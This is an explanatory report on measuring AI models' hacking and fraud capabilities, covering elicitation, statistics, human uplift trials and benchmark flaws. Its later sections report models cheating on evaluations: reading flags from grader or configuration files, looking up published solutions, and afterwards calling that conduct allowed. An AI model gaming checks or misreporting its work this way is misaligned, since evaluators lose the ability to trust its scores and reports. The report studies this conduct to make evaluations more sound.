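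Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research wondered whether outsiders would find improvements that a single team misses. In March 2025 they offered $7,500 in prizes for AI agents that competed against human teams on 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. They aimed for a difficulty at which their own older agent would solve about half, but it solved 14. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop and another took 17.

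The contest showed that the organisers' first estimate was too low, but it's weaker evidence for crowdsourcing than they suggest. One of the four agents that solved 19 challenges was Palisade's own, an off-the-shelf version of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with a suitable prompt. The organisers could have learned most of what the contest revealed by trying that agent first. The challenges were also too easy to show whether the 500 hours had been worth it.

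The agents' scores did differ clearly in the larger Cyber Apocalypse competition a week later. The agent with 500 hours of development solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. Someone who saw only the Claude Code agent's score might have concluded that the underlying model was bad at hacking.

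Attackers can improve an agent without any help from outside. Wei and colleagues tried five ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open-weight model:

- make more attempts at each task;
- allow more turns in each attempt;
- have the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure;
- have the model redesign the agent's workflow;
- train the model further on its own successful attempts.

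Researchers used eight hours of computing time on one high-end chip, which would cost perhaps $25 to rent, to improve an agent's score on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The puzzles in InterCode-CTF are easy, and the final test used only 36 of them, so the result may not carry over to harder attacks. But it does show that a developer who releases a model's weights can't assume attackers will use the model unmodified.

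Better scaffolds may matter less than they used to. AISI's trends report found that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds on software problems shrank after late 2024, perhaps because newer models need less help to plan and correct themselves. One simple precaution is to try two scaffolds. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with its own scaffold and with one from the company that wrote the challenges.

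AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist meant to make elicitation less dependent on individual talent. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures, try the standard prompting techniques and record what did and didn't help. AISI cites research suggesting that good elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since a novice may only know how to type a request, while a skilled group could build agents that check one another's work.

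### What a few runs can show

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators often make only ten, and chance has a large effect on the result. If a model completes a range in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%.

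Ten failures in ten runs also don't rule out a true success rate of 25%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). To rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 failures without a success, which would cost about $5,000 at $85 a run. AISI typically gives each of its narrow tasks five attempts, and five failures on one task don't rule out a rate of 45%, though the average over dozens of tasks is much more precise.

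Evaluators can save money by using the results so far to decide where to do more runs. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

### When one success is enough

A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can try again.

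Wei and colleagues distinguish between attacks that leave the target unchanged and attacks that don't. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws or guessing the password behind a stolen hash can start again as often as they like, so the chance of at least one success is the better measure for these attacks. But a login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and a company that notices an intruder will change its defences. If an attacker gets only one try, the average success rate across attempts is the better measure.

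The average also matters to criminals with many possible victims. With a 30% chance against each of 100 similar companies, they can expect to break into about 30, and it makes little difference to them which ones. Defenders checking their own software can retry freely, so one success may be all they need.

AISI's main statistic in its tests before a model's release is pass@k, which, like OpenAI's pass@12, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Evaluators can calculate it by making exactly k attempts, or by making more and working out how often a random selection of k would include a success. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, this is

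pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With OpenAI's 16 attempts, a model that solves a challenge only once gets a pass@12 of 75% for it (1 − 455/1,820), and a model that solves it twice gets 95%.

You can't calculate pass@k from an average over many tasks without the results for each task. Suppose two models both average 30% on a test. One solves 30% of the tasks every time and never solves the others, so it still scores 30% with ten attempts per task. The other has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so it scores about 97% with ten. The second model would be far more dangerous if used by someone who can keep trying.

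### Whether every score is a lower bound

Evaluators often describe their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The argument goes like this:

1. An evaluator can try only some of the possible prompts, scaffolds, budgets and numbers of attempts.
2. An attacker can copy the best set-up the evaluator found, and can also try others.
3. Some of the others may work better, including some that nobody has invented yet.
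4. So the most an attacker could get out of the model is at least what the evaluator measured, and probably more.

The evidence on tokens and scaffolds supports the third step. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search strategies.

But measured scores can be too high as well as too low. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may have a true success rate of only 7%. The evaluator may have tuned the prompt to the test tasks, or the model may have found a shortcut that doesn't exist in any real target. As with Zero Energy, a lower bound on a model's success rate in a test is not a lower bound on its success rate against a real company.

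A more basic objection is that testing with an unlimited budget doesn't help answer any practical question. A program that typed random characters would eventually produce a working exploit, so with unlimited tokens and attempts, every model could complete almost any task whose result a computer can check. A score that is only a lower bound also doesn't show how much more the model can do. If evaluators respond to every low score by saying that more effort might have raised it, no test could reassure anyone that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

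The best answer to this objection is to test what a model can do with the amount a particular attacker would spend. A test that represents a lone novice might allow $100 and an ordinary scaffold, while one that represents a criminal group might allow $10,000 and several weeks of development. If the score levels off well before spending reaches that amount, a low score is fairly good evidence that the attacker would fail at the same task. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the evaluator has to spend more or admit that the question is open. METR (2026) similarly argues that a raw score is good enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending.

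This works less well for intelligence services, which can spend more on one target than an evaluator can spend on a whole test. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but a curve that is smooth up to 50 million tokens may not continue that way to 5 billion.

A test result can also become outdated. As tokens get cheaper, $100 buys a longer attempt, and a new scaffold can make an old model more capable. AISI cited new third-party agent frameworks as a reason to retest a model after its release. If the retest shows a dangerous capability, the developer can restrict a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights already downloaded.

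## Whether AI makes human attackers more capable

An agent's score doesn't show its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could achieve without it. The comparison group in an uplift trial usually has ordinary tools but no AI. A developer about to release a new model might instead give that group the models people can already use, because the release would add only the new model's improvement over them.

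### Measuring uplift

AI might let a novice do something they couldn't do before, let an expert work faster, or let an organised group attack more targets. A trial that measures only success rates can miss the last two. Suppose each of a ransomware group's attacks takes 40 hours of work, and one in ten succeeds. If AI does 30 of those hours, the group can make four times as many attacks in the same time and will have four times as many victims. But its success rate is still one in ten, so the trial would show no uplift.

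For novices, the usual measure is the difference in success rates:

uplift = x₁/n₁ − x₀/n₀

Here x₁ of the n₁ people with AI succeed, and x₀ of the n₀ people without it. The researchers should decide at random who gets AI, so that only chance and the AI itself can make the groups' results differ. If p₁ and p₀ are the two success rates, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

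Suppose 8 of 20 novices succeed with AI and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is 28 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 48. Because this range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group.

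*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes an early trial with 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in attacking systems, and the other half were novices with technical jobs outside security. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different one with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

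Comparing each person with themselves is efficient because it removes differences in skill between groups. But everyone used the model in the second hour, so the novices may have improved simply because they had practised in the first. Wan and colleagues also suspected that some volunteers were short of time by then. If a random half of the volunteers had started with the model, both effects would have balanced out. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 3 was a weak attacker by itself and never ran a successful exploit in 85 unattended attempts.

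### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. None of the 157 participants were expert hackers. Some were novices, and others were "technical", including people with some background in security. They attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

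RAND gave half the participants access to AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants had eight hours. They used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed an attack chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 percentage points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

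The 18-point difference could still reflect a real benefit. If RAND had divided the participants into four equal groups of about 39, and AI had raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%, the margin of error would have been 21 points, so the true effect could have been anywhere from −3 to 39 points. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people, which Aguirre and colleagues rightly call limited, is even weaker because it depends on comparing two uncertain effects.

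AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. The difference in motivation could partly come from the trial itself, since people who learn they won't get AI may be disappointed and give up sooner.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, including their long times would make the figures understate how much time AI saved.

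Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The trial measured what people got from models with safeguards, and the same people might have got more from equally capable models that never refused.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that it solved every one of them:

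| | Human trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chatbots from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| Who did the work | Novices and technical participants | The agent, after simple prompts from RAND's researchers |
| Time | Eight hours | Less than an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody completed them | Solved |

The challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

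The follow-up came out on 25 June 2026. RAND had published the trial four weeks earlier, when even the newest models in it were about nine months old. If cyber time horizons had kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they would have grown about fourfold in those nine months. Someone who read only the first report in June could have concluded that novices still could not complete the harder attacks, when a tool already on sale could do them.

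For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on uplift trials about their methods. The solutions the paper describes include standard libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions, which would make trials easier to repeat on newer models. RAND's follow-up shows why it is useful to keep the tasks. Repeating the human trial would have taken more than 1,200 hours of participants' time, while rerunning the challenges with an agent cost less than a restaurant meal for two.

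However, the follow-up doesn't measure uplift, because it had no novices and no comparison group. The models, the software around them and the people using them all changed at once, so the results don't show which change mattered most. One model also benefited from progress that another model had left on the target, so at least one success wasn't fully independent.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in under an hour. That is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but the people typing them knew the challenges were solvable. They also call it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This is a larger inference, because a real novice must first find such a system and may face someone defending it.

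### When people get less than the model can give

A university hacking competition provides better evidence of how much the person matters, because people and agents used the same models on the same 17 new challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had 24 hours and an assistant based on Claude models. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours, for less than $100, and would have placed second among the human teams.

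The chat records help explain why. Participants had expected to work through problems with the assistant, but most often they pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and returned the output within half a minute, with little sign of having thought about it. An agent with direct access to a command line could do the same thing faster than a person who only passes commands and output back and forth.

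Tang and colleagues found that participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. The less experienced participants also received 91% of the refusals; one was refused after asking outright for a target's social security number. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges participants had already solved with AI, so the measure partly reflects hacking skill.

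The agents' advantage also depended on their scaffolds. Two agents built specifically for hacking competitions did much worse than Claude Code running the same models, because their tools were too restrictive. Every participant in the study had AI, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

Still, a low score for people using AI doesn't prove that the model can't help much. Some of them will learn to use it better, or switch to an agent that needs less help from them. Evaluators can separate the model's ability from its users' by also testing the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this for biology, comparing novices who used AI, novices who didn't, models alone and human experts. If RAND's trial had included the same four groups, it would have shown how much of the models' ability the participants failed to use.

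### Evidence on experts

RAND's trial left out expert hackers, and CyberSecEval 3 included only about 31, who used a model from 2024. The security-training company Hack The Box has newer data from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams.

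*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams in the same competition and weaker results for less skilled ones. The two accounts may be compatible, because a team that already solves most of the challenges has little room to solve more but can still solve them much faster.

A bigger problem is that the teams chose whether to use AI. People who set up an agent for a competition are probably more committed than the average team that signs up, and might have done better than average even without it. The rankings also depend on the results, so a low-ranked AI team and a low-ranked human team may have started with different skills. NeuroGrid therefore can't show whether experts or novices gain more from AI, but a trial that randomly assigned AI within each skill level could.

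### Fraud and attacks on people

These trials and competitions tested technical skills, but many attackers get in by deceiving someone. AISI's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers part of this gap. Its three scenarios, developed with police and policy experts, are romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Each has versions for a non-technical criminal, a technical one and an organised group.

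A test consists of 12 requests, two for each of six stages, from planning the fraud to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The requests state their criminal purpose in one version and disguise it in another. An AI grader scores each reply from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures how ready the material is to use in a crime, and "information access" measures how much the reply adds to what a web search would find.

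Across 14 models and 20,088 test configurations, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2 on actionability, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. 67.5% scored that low on information access. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more on actionability, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. Disguising the purpose raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points, but the supposed criminal's skill made little difference.

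These scores mostly reflect how readily a model complies. With disguised requests, a small Llama model with its safeguards removed had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, scored 1.45.

UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* doesn't show how much a strong model would help a fraudster if it never refused, because the only two models tested without safeguards were both small. Its conclusion that safety training, and not capability, determines the risk of misuse is therefore too strong.

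UK AISI also says that the most harmful replies came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The two modified models made up only about 7% of the model configurations, but 22.5% of their replies scored at least 4 on actionability. If every configuration received the same requests, these two produced only about a quarter of the replies that scored this high, and models without these modifications produced the rest.

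Mai and colleagues describe the uplift as relatively minimal, but they didn't measure it directly. Experts estimated what a web search would provide, and nobody attempted a simulated fraud with or without AI. The requests were also fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster could adapt them to the replies. The tests covered only text, although much reported AI fraud uses fake images and video.

Other tests have included a victim. Wan and colleagues used a language model as the victim of simulated phishing, which is cheap and easy to repeat, but the model may not react as a person would. Mai and colleagues mention an experiment with real people, in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. To measure uplift, researchers would also have to send similar volunteers phishing emails that criminals had written without AI.

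### Whether agents make uplift trials unnecessary

RAND's follow-up suggests an argument for no longer running human trials:

1. An agent can complete the attack after a simple prompt that requires no security knowledge.
2. Anyone who can install the agent can type that prompt.
3. So a novice with the agent will succeed about as often as the agent does alone.
4. Evaluators can therefore estimate the uplift by subtracting the novice's unaided success rate from the agent's, without recruiting new participants.

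This works quite well for RAND's harder challenges. Almost nobody could complete them unaided, and the agent solved them all, so the uplift for a novice who let the agent work without interfering would probably be close to 100 percentage points. Another trial on the same challenges would add little information.

The argument is weaker for real attacks, because real attackers must arrange much of what the challenge provides. AISI notes that Claude Mythos Preview carried out its multi-stage attacks when evaluators explicitly directed it and gave it network access. A novice who wants to steal from a company must choose a worthwhile target, find a way to reach its systems, and turn whatever the agent steals into money. The novice must also notice when the agent is stuck or wrongly reports success.

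Safeguards are another obstacle, and they may affect novices more than experts. In Tang and colleagues' study, nearly all the refusals went to people with little AI experience. A test with the safeguards off could therefore overstate novices' gains more than experts'.

These obstacles don't always prevent harm. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who used coding agents to break into at least 14 companies, although the agents refused some of his requests. There was no confirmation that he made any money, but a break-in can do a lot of damage even if the attacker can't profit from it.

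Experts may do better with an agent than the agent does alone. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people who tested such models in real settings say the models may still need significant human expertise to work effectively. An agent's score when working alone could therefore overestimate what a novice can do with it and underestimate what a specialist can do. The score also doesn't show how many working hours a specialist would save, or how many more companies a criminal group could attack.

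It makes sense to run an agent on the proposed tasks before recruiting participants. If the agent solves them easily from a simple prompt, the human trial should focus on what those tasks leave out. For example, novices could get an agent with its ordinary safeguards and a choice of several simulated companies to attack, but no hint about where to start.

Sperisen and colleagues also want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and they note that AI may be helping defenders too. If the defenders have AI, the results should be compared with those when neither side has it. Suppose novices break into 10% of the simulated companies when nobody has AI, 40% when only the novices have it, and 15% when both sides do. A trial that gave AI only to the attackers would measure an uplift of 30 percentage points, but companies whose defenders also had AI would see an increase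 of 5.

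## When a score misleads because of shortcuts, leaked answers or broken tasks

In the bakery challenge, the grader checks only that the agent submitted "FLAG-sourdough-58c1". An agent that noticed the missing permission check would pass, but an agent would also pass if it read the flag in the grader's files, remembered it from a blog post about the challenge, or saw it on the bakery's front page because the designer left it there by mistake. If the bakery's website never started, even an excellent agent would fail.

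A shortcut is a forbidden or unintended way of reaching the goal. Evaluators usually call this cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Contamination means the model has seen the answer, in its training data or during the test. A faulty task doesn't measure what its designer wanted because it is impossible, trivial or graded incorrectly.

These faults can occur together. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. The task was faulty, the answer had leaked, and reading it was a shortcut. The faults still need different remedies, because stricter rules won't fix a broken website, and a model that has memorized a published solution can still use it after the website is fixed.

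### Whether an unintended route is cheating

A model can cheat on a hacking test, even though hacking largely consists of finding routes that a system's designers didn't intend. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and how the task actually works. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or understanding that it is doing something wrong.

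In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw that sends a server into an endless loop. It instead overwhelmed the server with data, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. As in ExploitGym, whether this should count depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure, since GPT-4o took the server offline without exploiting the flaw. CAISI found successes that bypassed the intended flaw in 4.8% of its runs on its own version of CVE-Bench.

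It is more useful to ask whether an attacker facing the real target could take the agent's route than whether the evaluator intended it. Nobody intended the router error in Zero Energy, but real companies misconfigure routers, so the Astra models' route is evidence of hacking ability. AISI reasonably counted the runs that benefited from the error and added a caveat. No real company has a grader with the answer stored inside it, so an agent that breaks into the grader hasn't shown that it could rob the company. Breaking in may still take considerable skill, and the evaluator should report it as a separate finding.

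Looking things up is harder to classify. Someone who wants to exploit a two-year-old vulnerability will search for published exploit code. A test of what an attacker could achieve with a model should therefore allow such searches, but a test of whether the model can write exploits itself should not.

Unclear rules make this worse. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its Cybench instructions had never told models not to look up solutions. Its CVE-Bench instructions, by contrast, were broad enough to rule out downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do. The revised instructions allow source code but forbid looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. When the rules are vague, a score partly measures how each model interprets them, and a model that follows the intent of the instructions is at a disadvantage.

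### How often models attempt shortcuts

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models on its cyber tasks. The study defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The share of runs with at least one cheating attempt was 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

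The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is larger than the 95% margin, which would be about 4 points if the runs were independent. AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating and thinks a model's training matters more, but five models from two companies provide little evidence on this.

Many of these cheating attempts may have failed. Even if every attempt that AISI's monitor caught in GPT-5.4's runs had produced an undeserved success, the model's score would have been only about 14 points too high. AISI says its staff also read transcripts before publishing capability results, and that as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated those results. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates of attempted cheating could be higher.

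Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check for cheating. They called their conduct wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much more useful, as The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left none for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

#### A much higher estimate

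In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security firm dreadnode found far more cheating. They gave each of 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges and tools for searching the web. When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). The transcripts showed some form of cheating in 78 of those passes. Counting only the 132 "clean" passes lowers the rate to 26.1%.

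CAISI had earlier found cheated successes in only 0.3% of its Cybench runs, compared with about 15% for Kouremetis and colleagues. The gap is partly due to definitions, because CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass that showed a sign of cheating. CAISI's records also included many older models, and it caught only o3 and GPT-5 using online solutions to solve challenges.

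Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, but only two without cheating. When the researchers instructed it to solve the same challenges legitimately, it passed eleven, nine of them cleanly, so it had evidently been able to solve most of them without cheating. The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes from eight to twenty.

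A model that cheated on a task may therefore still have had the skill to solve it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the 22 models had 174 clean passes in total. If that is roughly what they could do honestly, the original count of 210 passes was about 21% too high, and the count of 132 clean passes among them was too low. Memory may also have helped with some of the 174, because the challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and many have published solutions.

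The instructions reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Models attempted it in 33.0% of runs without any instruction, 18.6% with the ordinary one and 8.5% with the strictest. Evaluators who use such instructions still have to check the transcripts.

### What to do with a cheated success

Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it, and the decision can matter more than anything else about the test. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

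| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is roughly 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about 19 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculates for software tasks.

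Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and scoring it as success assumes that it could. Excluding the runs isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

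The dreadnode results suggest that, where time allows, a better remedy is to rerun the affected tasks with clearer rules and closed loopholes. Evaluators would then measure what the model can do instead of assuming it. Rerunning takes the most time on long tasks, which are the ones where METR needed it, and an outside tester with a few days of access may not have that time.

### Answers the model has already seen

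Players often publish write-ups of capture-the-flag challenges after a competition. A model may have seen these in training or may find them online during the test. A challenge newer than the model can't be in its training data, but an agent with web access may still find the solution.

*Reveree* (2026) measured memorization directly by giving models only the descriptions of old challenges, without the files needed to solve them. Claude Opus 4.7 exactly reproduced 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, a high-school competition, and got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9%. These percentages are consistent with 2 and 7 of 27 challenges. No model produced a complete flag for challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from a university competition. However, this test can miss a model that remembers how to solve a challenge but not its flag.

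*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of the older challenges in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of new ones from five live competitions, for which solutions didn't exist yet. Memorized solutions may explain some of the difference, but the live challenges may also have been harder. When the researchers told agents to ignore anything they knew about a specific challenge, the success rate on the old challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to contamination, but it amounts to only 14 of 360 results, and the instruction could also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge.

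Other comparisons found no effect. *AICrypto* (2025) covers 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which have official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85, possibly because they were harder. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), which tests whether an agent can reproduce flaws in the Linux kernel, reports no clear difference in success rates between 58 flaws fixed before the model's training data ended and 42 fixed later. With groups this small and a success rate near 50%, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could be chance.

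Contamination happens, but its extent seems to depend heavily on the test. It is probably worst for easy, popular puzzles that many people have written about.

#### Keeping answers out of reach

The most direct defence is to keep the tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do with many of theirs, but then outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes or repeat the results.

Live competitions supply new tasks that everyone can examine afterwards. Lee and colleagues built a system that enters several agents through a single team account, so that they don't fill the scoreboard with extra teams. The system keeps each agent unaware of the others' progress and passes on only the first correct answer to each challenge. But competitions differ in difficulty, so a higher score in October than in March doesn't prove that agents have improved.

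Evaluators can also use vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training ended. HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology's *LiveCVEBench*, which tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities, keeps adding new ones to make this possible. Specialised tests may have few such vulnerabilities to draw on. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) includes only three distinct vulnerabilities that are definitely newer than the models tested.

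Even a recently disclosed vulnerability may appear in a model's training data. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) points out that research or exploits may circulate before a vulnerability gets its CVE number. Testing only new flaws also makes the test less like a real attack, because many company networks still run old software.

An old vulnerability can still make a fair test if the answer changes with each run, as in ExploitBench. The kernel benchmark also changes its answers between runs, though an agent that has memorised a public exploit may still find the flaw faster. In a simulated company, evaluators could change the usernames, passwords and machine names before every run. They can also add a distinctive string called a canary to the task files. If a model can later reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data.

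### Tasks that nobody can solve and tasks that anyone can

Impossible tasks lower a score and trivial ones raise it, so a benchmark with both can look sound on average and still mislead. Suppose 10% of the tasks are impossible and another 10% give the answer away. A model that can solve 20% of the sound tasks will score 26%, and one that can solve 90% of them will score 82%. The faulty tasks raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger model's, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 percentage points to 56.

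Faulty tasks are common. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the NYU CTF Bench challenges they checked needed repair because of missing or incomplete files, set-up problems and wrong classifications. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI tool that examined 168 benchmarks in nine fields, not only security, and flagged critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on two well-known coding and command-line benchmarks by nearly 10% and changed the ranking of models. The increase suggests that, on these two benchmarks, impossible or wrongly graded tasks lowered scores more than tasks that gave away answers raised them.

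#### Flags left in plain sight

Giveaways may be the larger problem in capture-the-flag tests. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced how six models obtained 1,056 flags in four benchmarks. They found a record of an actual attack for 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the flag by reasoning, as one might with a simple code. They found evidence of neither for the remaining 16.2%.

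Most of the unsupported flags were exposed somewhere the agent could read them. The researchers counted 151 such cases, compared with 17 in which the model had memorized the flag or looked it up. This method underestimates contamination, because a model that carries out a memorized published solution leaves a record that looks like a genuine attack.

Cybench had the highest share of recovered flags with no support, at 31%. When Milner and colleagues accepted only flags with a recorded attack behind them, each model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. That standard is too strict because it also rejects flags that models worked out legitimately.

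Only five of the challenges had an exposed flag that all six models found. In many others, one model carried out an attack while another got the flag without one. A designer who tests a challenge on a single model, or watches one expert solve it, could therefore miss the fault.

ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two major fixes that stopped agents from passing without a valid exploit. Success rates fell as a result, so v2.0 scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier version.

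#### Errors in marking

A model can score badly on a multiple-choice exam because the testing software fails to record its answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight sets of security questions, 48,662 in all. The software for one set stopped recording a model's reply at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software recorded nothing and the model failed. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

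Some of the answer keys were also wrong. The researchers used disagreement among models to pick out suspicious questions, and an automated checker confirmed errors in 238 of the 998 it examined (24%). Those 238 are about half a percent of all the questions, but the true share of errors could be higher, because this method can't find a wrong answer in the key if most models give the same answer.

When Berriche and colleagues marked every set consistently, nine of ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one set. A company that chooses a security model from a published ranking may end up with the one that best suits the marking software.

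### Whether to connect a test to the internet

Internet access makes a cyber test more realistic. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the connection to install software, and sometimes to consult reference material, as a human attacker might.

But internet access also lets an agent look up the answers to any published test. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Their records contain 71 attempts to cheat, mostly by copying the flag from a website. Some of the other searches may have been ordinary research, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

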